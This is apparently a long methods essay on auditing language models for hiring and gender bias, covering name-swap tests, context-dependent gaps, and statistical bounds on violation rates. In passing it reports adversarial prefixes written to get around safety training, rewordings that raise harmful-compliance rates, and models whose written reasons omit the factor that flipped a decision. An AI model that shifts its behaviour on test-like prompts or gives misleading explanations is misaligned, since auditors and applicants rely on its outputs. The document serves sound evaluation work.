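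A consistent shift in one direction doesn't prove that the model is responding to the attribute, because paraphrasing can cause one too. In the pain study, paraphrases significantly shifted GPT-2's average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons, before correction for multiple tests. The tester should therefore compare the average signed effect of the swap with that of the paraphrase, or make the swap in both directions, as in Bias in Bios.

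Even if the name has no consistent effect, a model that changes one answer in seven after a small rewording has a serious fault, because its decisions are arbitrary. A wrong diagnosis is no less harmful to the patient because a synonym could also have caused it. Arbitrariness needs a different remedy from a preference for one group, and the law may treat it differently. But if a model refuses Lakisha and would have accepted Emily with the same record, the name made the difference in that case, even if a paraphrase would also have changed the answer. The baseline casts doubt on the broader claim that the model is especially sensitive to race.

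For the same reason, a tester should not subtract the baseline from the violation rate. If a swap changes the decision on 14.9 percent of the pairs that ought to match, and the test counts any change as a violation, the violation rate is 14.9 percent, not the 0.8 left after subtraction. Sampling noise, however, can create violations even when the name has no effect. A certificate based on single sampled answers would bound the combined rate of random and name-related disagreement. To bound the effect of the name alone, a tester needs a detector that uses probabilities or many repeated answers.

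## Whether fairness survives a changed context

A company might test a hiring model with a short prompt, then use it with a much longer one that describes the firm and tells the model to be selective. A small gap between the answers for White and Black names in the test is reassuring only if it stays small with the longer prompt. To check this, the tester adds the same new text to both prompts in each pair and sees whether the gap between the two answers changes. A baseline edit, by contrast, shows how far a rewording moves a single answer.

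### A limit for every context

Let $g(c)$ be the fairness gap in context $c$, which the tester measures by keeping the instructions and background fixed and averaging over many applicants. A model is *robustly fair* over a set of contexts $C$ if

$$|g(c)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

where $\tau$ is the largest gap the tester will accept. This is stricter than a limit on the average gap, as three invented models show. The tester tries each one in ten contexts and accepts gaps of up to 3 percentage points.

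| Gaps in the ten contexts | Average gap | Largest gap | Robustly fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in nine contexts, 10 points in one | 1 | 10 | No |
| 6 points for White names in five, 6 points for Black names in five | 0 | 6 | No |
| 2 points for White names in all ten | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The only model that passes has the largest average gap. The other two have smaller averages because averaging dilutes a large gap or cancels opposite ones. An employer whose prompts all resembled the one bad context in the top row would get a 10-point gap, whatever the model's average.

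A model can be robustly fair even if its answers change with the context. If it selects 90 percent of both groups for interviews under ordinary instructions and 20 percent of both under selective ones, most of its answers have changed, as they should, but the gap between the groups is still zero. The definition also allows violations in opposite directions to cancel within a single context. To rule out such violations, a tester also needs to limit the violation rate in each context.

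When a test covers many contexts, the largest measured gap tends to be too high because of noise. Suppose a perfectly fair model is tested on 1,000 pairs in each of 20 contexts, and 10 percent of its decisions flip, equally often in each direction. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 1 point, so the largest of the 20 will typically be about 2 points. To show with 95 percent confidence that every true gap is below 3 points, the tester needs every measured gap to be below about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the model has only a 2 percent chance of passing in all 20 contexts. With 4,000 pairs per context, it would almost always pass.

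### Company details and selective hiring

Karvonen and Marks tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 111 real information technology résumés, changing the names and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a one-line legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. With simple prompts, racial gaps were at most about 2 points, so the instructions appeared to work. When the researchers added Meta's name, job locations and text from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

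For three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), the result also depended on whether the model had to give an explanation before answering.

| Context | Form of the answer | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Yes" or "no" only | Near zero |
| Details about Meta | "Yes" or "no" only | 6 to 9 points for Black candidates |
| Details about Meta | Brief reasoning, then "yes" or "no" | None measurable |
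| Details about Meta, accept only the top 10 percent | Brief reasoning, then "yes" or "no" | Gap returns, for Black candidates |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone under the selective instruction. A company that tested only the third combination would have concluded that asking for reasons solved the problem. Gender gaps favoured women and followed a similar pattern, but were generally smaller.

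These figures are averages over the four instructions against bias, so they can hide larger gaps. For single combinations of model, context and instruction, the difference in interview rates reached 15 percentage points. The researchers suspected that Meta's remarks about diversity had caused the preference for Black and female candidates, but the gaps were of similar size after they deleted those remarks. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with details about General Motors and Palantir.

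Part of the increase may have occurred because the models accepted nearly everyone in the simple version, which left little room for a gap. Mistral Small accepted 87 percent of candidates in that version but only 40 percent in the realistic one. For a preference of fixed size in log-odds, the gap in acceptance rates is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate. This is 0.11 at 87 percent and 0.24 at 40 percent, so a gap of 2 points would have grown to about 4 even if the model's preference had not changed. The remaining 7 points suggest that the preference itself grew stronger. This calculation is rough because it treats all candidates as equally likely to succeed, but it shows that a test in which almost everyone passes can understate the gap in a more selective process.

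Removing names doesn't necessarily prevent the effect. In another experiment, Karvonen and Marks anonymized the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. When the prompt included details about Meta, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. However, they had derived an edit to the models' internal activity from explicit racial signals, and it also reduced this gap, which is their best evidence that race was involved.

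In conditions with significant gaps, neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet under a milder selective instruction, where interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and the reasoning never mentioned either attribute. In one case, the same record of military IT work appeared under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model accepted Williams, describing her skills as transferable, but rejected Baker, saying his experience was mostly in government and the military.

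Some of those 63 decisions might have flipped after any small edit, in which case the explanations omitted nothing about race. But random flips would not produce a consistent 10-point gap. An employer who reads the explanations one at a time would find a plausible reason for each decision and could easily miss the pattern.

The experiment is good evidence that fairness can depend on context, but weaker evidence of how large the gaps are today. Gao and colleagues found that nine of thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, a bias in the same direction, but they did not vary the company's details in this way. The prompts in the 2025 experiment also lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would normally include.

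### Gaps that cancel across occupations

More recent models have a different weakness. In *Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the American labour market, from prompts that varied only the applicant's gender. The models then scored the applicants and recommended salaries. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

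The gap in scores between women and men was close to zero when averaged over all occupations. But women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where women hold fewer than 10 percent of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80 percent. Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School comments in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that such a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, so he recommends auditing each occupation separately.

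Small differences in scores can matter when an employer applies a cut-off. In a simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. A difference of an eighth of a standard deviation can produce a gap of about this size. Suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but women's scores average an eighth of a standard deviation lower. If the employer accepts everyone above the men's median, 50 percent of men and 45 percent of women pass.

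Two mechanisms contributed to the gaps. In an ordinary paired test, the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, and the models scored it differently. But the models had also written different résumés for women, with more emphasis on friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a separate program could identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other direct references. A paired test of the screening stage alone would miss these differences in writing, because it holds the rest of the résumé constant.

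Giving the models detailed information about education and experience made the résumés more alike, but the bias in scoring remained. Instructing the models to be gender-neutral had almost no effect, while instructing them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent. In salary advice, recommendations for women were on average 1.6 percent lower, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When a name rather than an explicit statement indicated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more.

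Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar pattern in Mexico when they tested automated screening on more than 14,000 synthetic CVs, changing only the name and gender. Candidates had an advantage in jobs dominated by their own gender.

Carrasco Farré suggests that these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed. They probably explain some of the disagreement, since a study's average depends on which occupations it includes. But Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, found a preference for women in every occupation tested, so the choice of occupations can't explain that result. He gave 22 models a job description and two equally suitable CVs, one with a male first name and the other with a female first name, and asked them to choose. He presented each pair twice, with the names swapped, so differences between the CVs can't explain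 the preference either. The format may matter, because a model that compares a man and a woman side by side is doing a different task from one that scores each alone.

The direction of racial gaps also varies between studies. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 résumés. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. In the experiments with company details, by contrast, Black candidates had the advantage. A correction that adds points for one group could therefore widen the gap in another context.

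### An irrelevant pronoun

A change of context can also be as small as one added sentence. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to choose "he" or "she" for the blank in sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". Nothing in the sentence indicated the mechanic's gender. They then put another sentence in front, in which the mechanic told the customer that "her" or "his" car would be ready in the morning. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender either.

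All five models nevertheless became more likely to choose "she" for the mechanic when the customer was female. Four of the models had tended to follow common stereotypes about who does which job, but adding the extra sentence weakened or eliminated that tendency. In most models, the customer's pronoun predicted the answer better than any other feature the researchers measured. Unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had much smaller effects.

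The extra sentence had largely replaced one arbitrary influence on the answers with another. A tester who compared the answers only with job stereotypes might miss this and conclude that the sentence had made the models fairer.

A model that tended to repeat the last pronoun would be fairly easy to predict. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for a more complicated dependence on context, using a mathematical framework called Contextuality-by-Default. The framework accounts for how the context shifts each answer taken separately, then tests whether the answers still depend on the context in a way those shifts can't explain. This remaining dependence appeared in 19 percent of the 180 sentence pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, 22 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 27 percent for GPT-OSS 20B, 39 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 52 percent for Phi-4.

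A pair counts toward these percentages if the dependence appeared with the two answer choices in either order, and the order made a large difference. For GPT-OSS, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the dependence when "he" came first, but only 3 percent did when "she" came first. The models were also small, and the researchers had no human comparison, so we don't know how often people would make the same mistake.

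Kumar and colleagues conclude that, in many cases, each context may need its own evaluation. Their result undermines the idea of measuring a model's bias once and subtracting it in every context. But testers can still sample contexts from a stated distribution and estimate how often the model fails, even if they can't predict which contexts will make it fail.

Bias is more stable under some other changes, such as prompt format. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by asking which of two workers a pronoun referred to. It measured how much more often the models chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male, using plain text completion, direct questions, and questions preceded by worked examples. The pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.94 between formats.

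Gaps can change size even when the correlation between them is high. For Llama 3 70B, the average unsigned gap fell from 22 points in plain completion to 10 points with direct questions. If every gap halves, the correlation between the old and new gaps is still 1, but a model that exceeded a limit on gap size may now fall within it. The two studies' results may also differ because Sivakumar and colleagues changed the format of the task, whereas Kumar and colleagues added a competing gender cue.

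### Prompts that look like tests

Developers can train models on published bias tests, many of which look alike. A model could therefore learn to answer prompts of that type carefully without being equally careful elsewhere. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined this possibility with six open models. Their prompts described a person by a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and they measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender explicitly and whether they contained the kind of instruction common in tests.

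The researchers measured each shift on a scale from 0, when the probabilities stay the same, to 1, when they no longer overlap:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{w} |P_1(w) - P_2(w)|$$

$P_1(w)$ and $P_2(w)$ are the shares of probability that pronoun $w$ receives under the two prompts. If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "they" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that looked more like a gender-bias test increased the use of "they" and reduced that of "he". Counting the chosen pronouns instead of reading their probabilities made the shifts look larger.

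Gao and Kreiss also slightly changed the prompts of two published bias tests to mention gender more prominently. The bias scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed direction.

This shows that test-like wording can change the result, but not that a model recognizes a test. Asking for "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" instead of "the word" changes what is being requested as well as how much the prompt looks like a test. Gao and Kreiss say they are not claiming that the models know they are being tested, since ordinary learning from text could produce the same behaviour.

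In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, both the simple and the realistic prompts included instructions against bias, so the mere mention of race or gender can't explain why the gap appeared only with the realistic ones. The simple prompts might still have looked more like a test in other ways. A tester could investigate further by sending the same applicants through an employer's actual prompt and a conventional test prompt, while keeping acceptance rates similar. Gao and Kreiss suggest mixing in unrelated questions, using many different prompts and reporting the whole range of results.

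### Fragile fairness and fragile measurement

When a bias score changes with the context, the model may be treating people differently, or the score may be measuring something else. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) illustrate this problem in *Contextual StereoSet*, which tested 13 models on incomplete statements about social groups. Each statement had a stereotypical ending, an ending that contradicted the stereotype and an unrelated ending. An introduction set the place, the year, the style of conversation and whether the observer was "someone like you" or "someone unlike you". The most detailed version of the test combined these into 360 contexts for each of 50 statements.

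Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotypical answers by up to 9 points. The increase was significant in four of the six models tested on the detailed version and in all eight tested on a larger version with 4,229 items and fewer contexts. A dissimilar observer raised the share by 13 points for DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 for Grok 4.1, but hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Presenting the conversation as gossip increased stereotypical answers in some models and reduced them in others. For Llama and Mistral models, adding context lowered the share overall, so a test without context would have made them look worse.

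However, the question was which ending "most people would consider typical". A model that predicts more stereotyping among people in 1990 than among people in 2030 may be right. The study's hiring example has the same problem. GPT-3.5 chose a Howard University graduate 20 percent of the time for 2024 and 2 percent for 1985, but the question was whom most hiring managers would prefer, which is a question about history. The three candidates also had different qualifications. Basu and Chakraborty accept that their scores don't measure harm in actual use, but the results do show that a stereotype score from one setting may not hold in another.

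Wording can have a large effect even when the task stays the same. Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, adapted the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering to Bangladesh, in both English and Bangla. Its ambiguous questions describe two people without saying which one did something, so the correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \left(2 \times \frac{\text{stereotypical answers}}{\text{all answers that name a person}} - 1\right)$$

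If a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 questions, names the stereotyped person in 30 and the other person in 10, its score is 0.4 × (2 × 30/40 − 1) = 0.20.

GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 under three wordings of the instructions. All the scores were positive, so the direction of the bias never changed, but the ranking of the models did. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models under one wording and the most biased under another. This reversal is weaker evidence that wording matters than GPT-4.1-mini's range, because Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost the same under the first wording (0.210 and 0.218), and most of Qwen's runs with the other wordings used different software.

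English scores also predicted Bangla scores poorly. Under the main wording, three of the four models were less biased in Bangla than in English, and Gemini was more biased. For GPT-4.1-mini, the comparison reversed under another wording.

To find out whether a context has a consistent effect, a tester can try several wordings in each context. These invented results show the gap in interview rates, in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring White names:

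| Model and context | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, short prompt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Model A, company details | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Model B, short prompt | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Model B, company details | 8 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

Company details create a preference for White names in model A, whose gap rises by about 8 points under every wording. In model B, their effect depends on the wording, and the average gap doesn't change. A tester who used only wording 1 would conclude that company details create the preference in both models.

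The tester should then run model B again with new applicants. If the 8-point gap disappears, it was noise. If it persists, the general claim about company details is still wrong, but the model is unfair with wording 1. An employer who uses that wording will reject qualified Black applicants because of the gap, whatever the results for the other wordings.

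## What a random sample of prompts can guarantee

If testers draw prompt pairs at random from a stated distribution, they can use the results to bound how often the model fails across the whole distribution, including on untested pairs.

### From a count to a bound

The tester starts by writing down the distribution. For a hiring model, it could be a random choice of one item from each of five lists: 5,000 résumés, 200 job descriptions, 40 wordings of the instructions, 100 White names and 100 Black names. These combine into 400 billion possible pairs of prompts. The tester draws pairs independently, sends them to the model and records whether each is a violation.

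Suppose that 50 randomly drawn pairs produce no violations. The violation rate may still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, the probability of drawing 50 clean pairs would be 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. If it were 20 percent, the probability would be about 1 in 70,000. The result therefore makes a rate of 20 percent implausible but is consistent with a rate of 1 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on the total number of possible pairs, so 50 draws are as informative about 400 billion pairs as about 400,000.

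The *Clopper-Pearson method*, which dates from 1934, turns this reasoning into an interval. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which a count as low as the one observed would have only a 2.5 percent chance. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the one observed would have a 2.5 percent chance. For $x$ violations in $n$ pairs, the upper limit $\bar v$ solves

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k}\, \bar v^{\,k} (1-\bar v)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

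where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95 percent confidence. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that with no violations the solution is simply

$$\bar v = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

If all 50 pairs are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate is 7.1 percent, so the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the model passes on at least 92.9 percent of the distribution. If two of the 50 pairs were violations, the interval for the violation rate would run from 0.5 to 13.7 percent.

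The 95 percent means that if many testers used this method on many models, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. It doesn't mean that any given applicant has a 95 percent chance of fair treatment.

A certificate usually needs only the upper limit, so the tester can put the whole 5 percent chance of error on that side by replacing $\alpha/2$ with $\alpha$. For 50 clean pairs, this one-sided limit is 5.8 percent.

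### How many pairs a claim needs

To claim with one-sided 95 percent confidence that the violation rate is at most $b$, a tester who finds no violations needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-b)}$$

which is close to $3/b$ when $b$ is small.

| Claimed limit on the violation rate | Clean pairs needed | Violations the limit allows per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
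| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many pairs. Testing 2,995 pairs takes little effort when the model answers "yes" or "no", but if a person has to read two pages of advice for every pair, even 299 pairs take days.

A model that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If the true violation rate is 0.5 percent, the chance of 299 clean pairs is only about 22 percent. A tester can allow for this by planning a larger sample from the start. The 1 percent claim holds with up to one violation in 473 pairs, or up to two in 628. If the tester instead decides to extend the sample after a violation appears, the stated confidence no longer applies.

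The draws also have to be independent. Suppose a tester picks ten résumés at random, makes 100 pairs from each, and finds no violations. Treating these as 1,000 independent pairs gives a limit of 0.3 percent. But if the model's fairness depends mostly on the résumé, the tester has effectively examined only ten cases, which gives a limit of 26 percent. Drawing a new résumé for every pair avoids the problem.

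### A limit on the average gap

The violation rate ignores direction, so a tester may also want a limit on the average fairness gap. If each pair gives a result between −1 and 1, *Hoeffding's inequality* bounds the chance that the measured average $\bar g$ is far from the true average $g$:

$$\Pr\big(|\bar g - g| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-nt^2/2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a margin of ±8.6 percentage points at 1,000 pairs, which is larger than many of the gaps in the hiring experiments. A margin of ±1 point would require about 74,000 pairs.

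The margin is wide because the inequality assumes nothing about the results except their range, so it must hold even for a model that flips its decision on every pair, half the time in each direction. Most models flip far fewer decisions. If 10 percent of decisions flip, equally often each way, the usual approximation gives a margin of about 2 points at 1,000 pairs. A tester who wants to avoid the approximation can apply the Clopper-Pearson method to each direction separately. With 50 flips each way in 1,000 pairs, the limits on the gap are about 3 points either side of zero.

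Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 24,024 pairs, for which Hoeffding's margin would be 1.8 points. The measured gap of 2.1 points exceeds that margin and would rule out a gap of zero if the pairs were independent, but they were not.

### Certificates for language models

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied the Clopper-Pearson method to counterfactual tests. Their framework, LLMCert-B, starts from a *specification*, which consists of a distribution $\Delta$ of counterfactual prompt sets and a detector $D$ that returns 0 for unbiased answers. The certificate bounds the pass rate

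$$\Pr_{P \sim \Delta}\big[D(\text{answers to } P) = 0\big]$$

The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internal workings are secret.

The researchers took 250 unfinished sentences about professions from BOLD, a collection for studying bias in generated text, and asked each model to complete every sentence once about a man and once about a woman. They also took 48 stereotypes from another benchmark, DecodingTrust, and applied each to Black people and to white people. They then changed the context by putting the same randomly drawn prefix in front of both prompts in each pair. Some prefixes were random tokens, and others were adversarial text meant to get around a model's safety training. Each certificate used one pair of prompts and 50 random prefixes of one type, at a confidence level of 95 percent.

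These are the results for gender on the BOLD sentences. The first two columns are ordinary benchmark scores, which are the share of results that the detector judged unbiased. The last two columns are lower and upper bounds on the pass rate, averaged over the 250 certificates.

| Model | No prefix | One fixed adversarial prefix | Random tokens | Varied adversarial prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
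| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

All the models are old, and the figures are no guide to current ones. They are still useful for showing how certificates behave.

GPT-4 scored almost perfectly both without a prefix and with the fixed adversarial one, but it did worse when the adversarial text varied. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks give too optimistic a picture. That is true of these benchmarks, but the drop came from using different prompts, and a plain average over the same prompts would have shown it too. The certificate adds a margin of error to that average. Varying the text did not always lower scores. On the DecodingTrust stereotypes, Mistral 7B scored 72.9 percent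 with the fixed prefix, while its average bounds with varied prefixes were 85 to 99 percent.

The random-token column is nearly the same for every model because, with 50 samples, even a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 0.929. Models that are unbiased 99.9 percent and 97 percent of the time would usually get very similar certificates. The researchers chose 50 after finding that larger samples changed the average bounds for Mistral only slightly. For a model with no violations in its sample, though, going from 50 samples to 1,000 lowers the upper limit of the two-sided interval for the violation rate from 7.1 to 0.4 percent, a difference an employer would care about.

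Averaging the bounds also hides differences between sentences. If a model passed 45 out of 50 times on every sentence, its average bounds would be 0.78 and 0.97. If it passed all 50 times on half of the sentences and 40 times on the rest, they would be 0.80 and 0.95. An employer could avoid the worse sentences only in the second case.

Averaging the intervals from a model's 250 certificates gives a much wider range than computing one interval for its average pass rate. The certificates use 12,500 samples in all, enough for Hoeffding's inequality to give the average pass rate to within 1.2 points. The published average interval for GPT-4 spans 16 points because it reflects the typical uncertainty about one sentence.

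### What the detector misses

A certificate puts a bound on the rate of violations that the detector reports. Chaudhary and colleagues used a simulation with artificial results to confirm that their intervals contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The simulation tested how the intervals are calculated, but not whether the detector identifies violations correctly.

For the BOLD sentences, the detector used regard scores, which rate how favourably a text portrays someone. To check it, the researchers had three people judge each of 490 randomly chosen pairs of completions, 70 from each of seven models. The detector's result matched the majority judgment for 76 percent of the pairs. People agreed with 93 percent of its bias findings, but it detected only half of the pairs that people considered biased. These figures imply that people found bias in about 45 percent of the pairs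 and the detector in 24 percent.

If a detector catches a share $s$ of the true violations, and a certificate limits the detected rate to $b$, the true rate can be as high as $b/s$. For fifty pairs with no detected violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is therefore 14.2 percent at $s = 0.5$, instead of 7.1 percent. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that their bounds on the pass rate are probably too high for this reason.

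The one-half figure is an estimate from roughly 220 biased pairs, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the detector catches only 43 percent of biased pairs, the limit rises to about 17 percent. Because either estimate could be wrong, the combined claim holds with 90 percent confidence rather than 95.

False alarms push the other way. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a correction that covers both kinds of error. The tester has people label a small set of answers and uses it to estimate the detector's true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it wrongly flags. To show that the real failure rate is below $\alpha$, the tester then has to show that the flagged rate is below

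$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

The BOLD detector had a TPR of 0.50, and its other figures imply an FPR of about 0.03. To support a claim that fewer than 10 percent of pairs are violations, the flagged rate would have to be below 0.03 + 0.47 × 0.10, or 7.7 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly argues that raw rates from language models used as judges are usually biased, and that testers should estimate both error rates on labelled examples.

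The labelled examples need to resemble the answers under test. The BOLD detector flagged 0.2 percent of GPT-4's answers to prompts without a prefix as biased, far below its 3 percent false alarm rate in the human comparison. Its error rates must therefore depend on the type of text, and the share of violations it misses in ordinary prose may be above or below half.

Human labels are expensive. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the number needed by assuming limits on how bad the judge can be, which makes the estimated failure rate more precise but slightly biased. This trade-off is sensible for comparing two models but riskier for a certificate, because even a small bias can bring the true confidence below the stated level.

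The choice of detector also determines what counts as unfair. The BOLD detector flagged a pair if the two regard scores differed too much, but also if either text was disparaging enough, so equal insults to men and women could count as a violation. For the DecodingTrust stereotypes, the detector searched for phrases such as "I agree" and flagged a pair only if the model agreed with the stereotype about one group and not the other, so a model that agreed with it about both groups would pass.

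Refusals also counted as passes, because two refusals don't differ. GPT-4, Claude and the Llama models often declined to answer the adversarial prompts. Declining may be the right response to such a prompt, but it reveals little about how the model treats people when it does answer. If 40 of 50 pairs were refusals and the other ten showed no violation, the certificate would limit the violation rate to 7.1 percent. Based on those ten pairs alone, the rate among pairs the model answers could be as high as 31 percent. A hiring company needs the second figure, because its software will presumably answer.

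### Many certificates, and one pair at a time

Of 250 certificates at 95 percent confidence, up to 12.5 can be expected to miss the true rate. Chaudhary and colleagues produced about 6,850 certificates across nine models, so up to about 340 can be expected to miss, and nobody can tell which ones. This matters most when someone picks out the best or worst certificates afterwards, because extreme results are more likely than others to be flukes.

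A tester who wants all 250 to hold at once can divide the permitted error among them, giving each a 0.02 percent chance of being wrong instead of 5 percent. With 50 clean samples, the lower bound on the pass rate then falls from 0.929 to

$$0.0001^{1/50} \approx 0.83$$

To get back to 0.929, the tester would need 125 clean samples per certificate.

Even a correct certificate in LLMCert-B covers only one pair of prompts with varying prefixes. A good result for a sentence about software engineers implies nothing about nurses. The sentence also has to vary to support a claim about professions in general. The tester could use the same 12,500 samples to test 12,500 randomly drawn sentences with one prefix each. If none showed a violation, the one-sided upper limit on the violation rate for the whole population of sentences and prefixes would be 0.024 percent. But a single sample per sentence can't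 show which sentences tend to produce violations.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide evidence of how much one template can mislead. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt to deceive, and estimated the probability that a model would comply. Rewording often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent, and a tester who had certified the original wording would have had no warning of this. This was among the more extreme cases, and compliance with harmful requests is not the same as unfairness.

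The guarantee depends heavily on the distribution, so other people need to be able to inspect it. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. In a short program, the user specifies how to assemble a random prompt, which detector to use, how many samples to draw and what confidence to require. The paper rewrites the LLMCert-B test as such a program, with 1,000 samples instead of 50, but reports no new fairness results. In one of its own experiments, Qwen2-VL, a model that interprets images, had to say whether a car could turn right. The road was always unobstructed. With 200 images for each type of weather, the bounds on the model's success rate were 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather and 0.03 to 0.10 in heavy rain. Both certificates were sound, but the one for clear weather gave no indication of how badly the model did in heavy rain.

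### Violations too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical for very rare violations. To put an upper bound of one in a million on the violation rate, a tester would need about 3 million pairs with no violations. If no violations appear in a sample, the lower bound on the rate is zero, so the tester can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails occasionally.

Failures that are rare in single answers can still occur on many prompts when a model is sampled repeatedly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. With one answer per request at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74 percent.

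Their remedy is *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration by weighting each answer:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the original model}}{\text{probability of the answer under the altered model}}$$

Suppose the altered model misbehaves in 50 of 500 answers, and each of those 50 is a thousand times less likely under the original model. The estimated rate for the original is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no misbehavior in 500 answers. When compared with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples, the method was about as accurate as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers.

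The result is an estimate, not a bound. It is correct on average over repeated runs, but a single run can be much too low if the original model misbehaves in a way the altered one rarely does. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial model seldom has.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests with a risk of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

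$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Even if 99.9 percent of requests are below the threshold, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will be above it. The researchers made their predictions from 30 percent of the reworded requests, and the predictions matched the results on the other 70 percent well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the second group closely resembled one in the first. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

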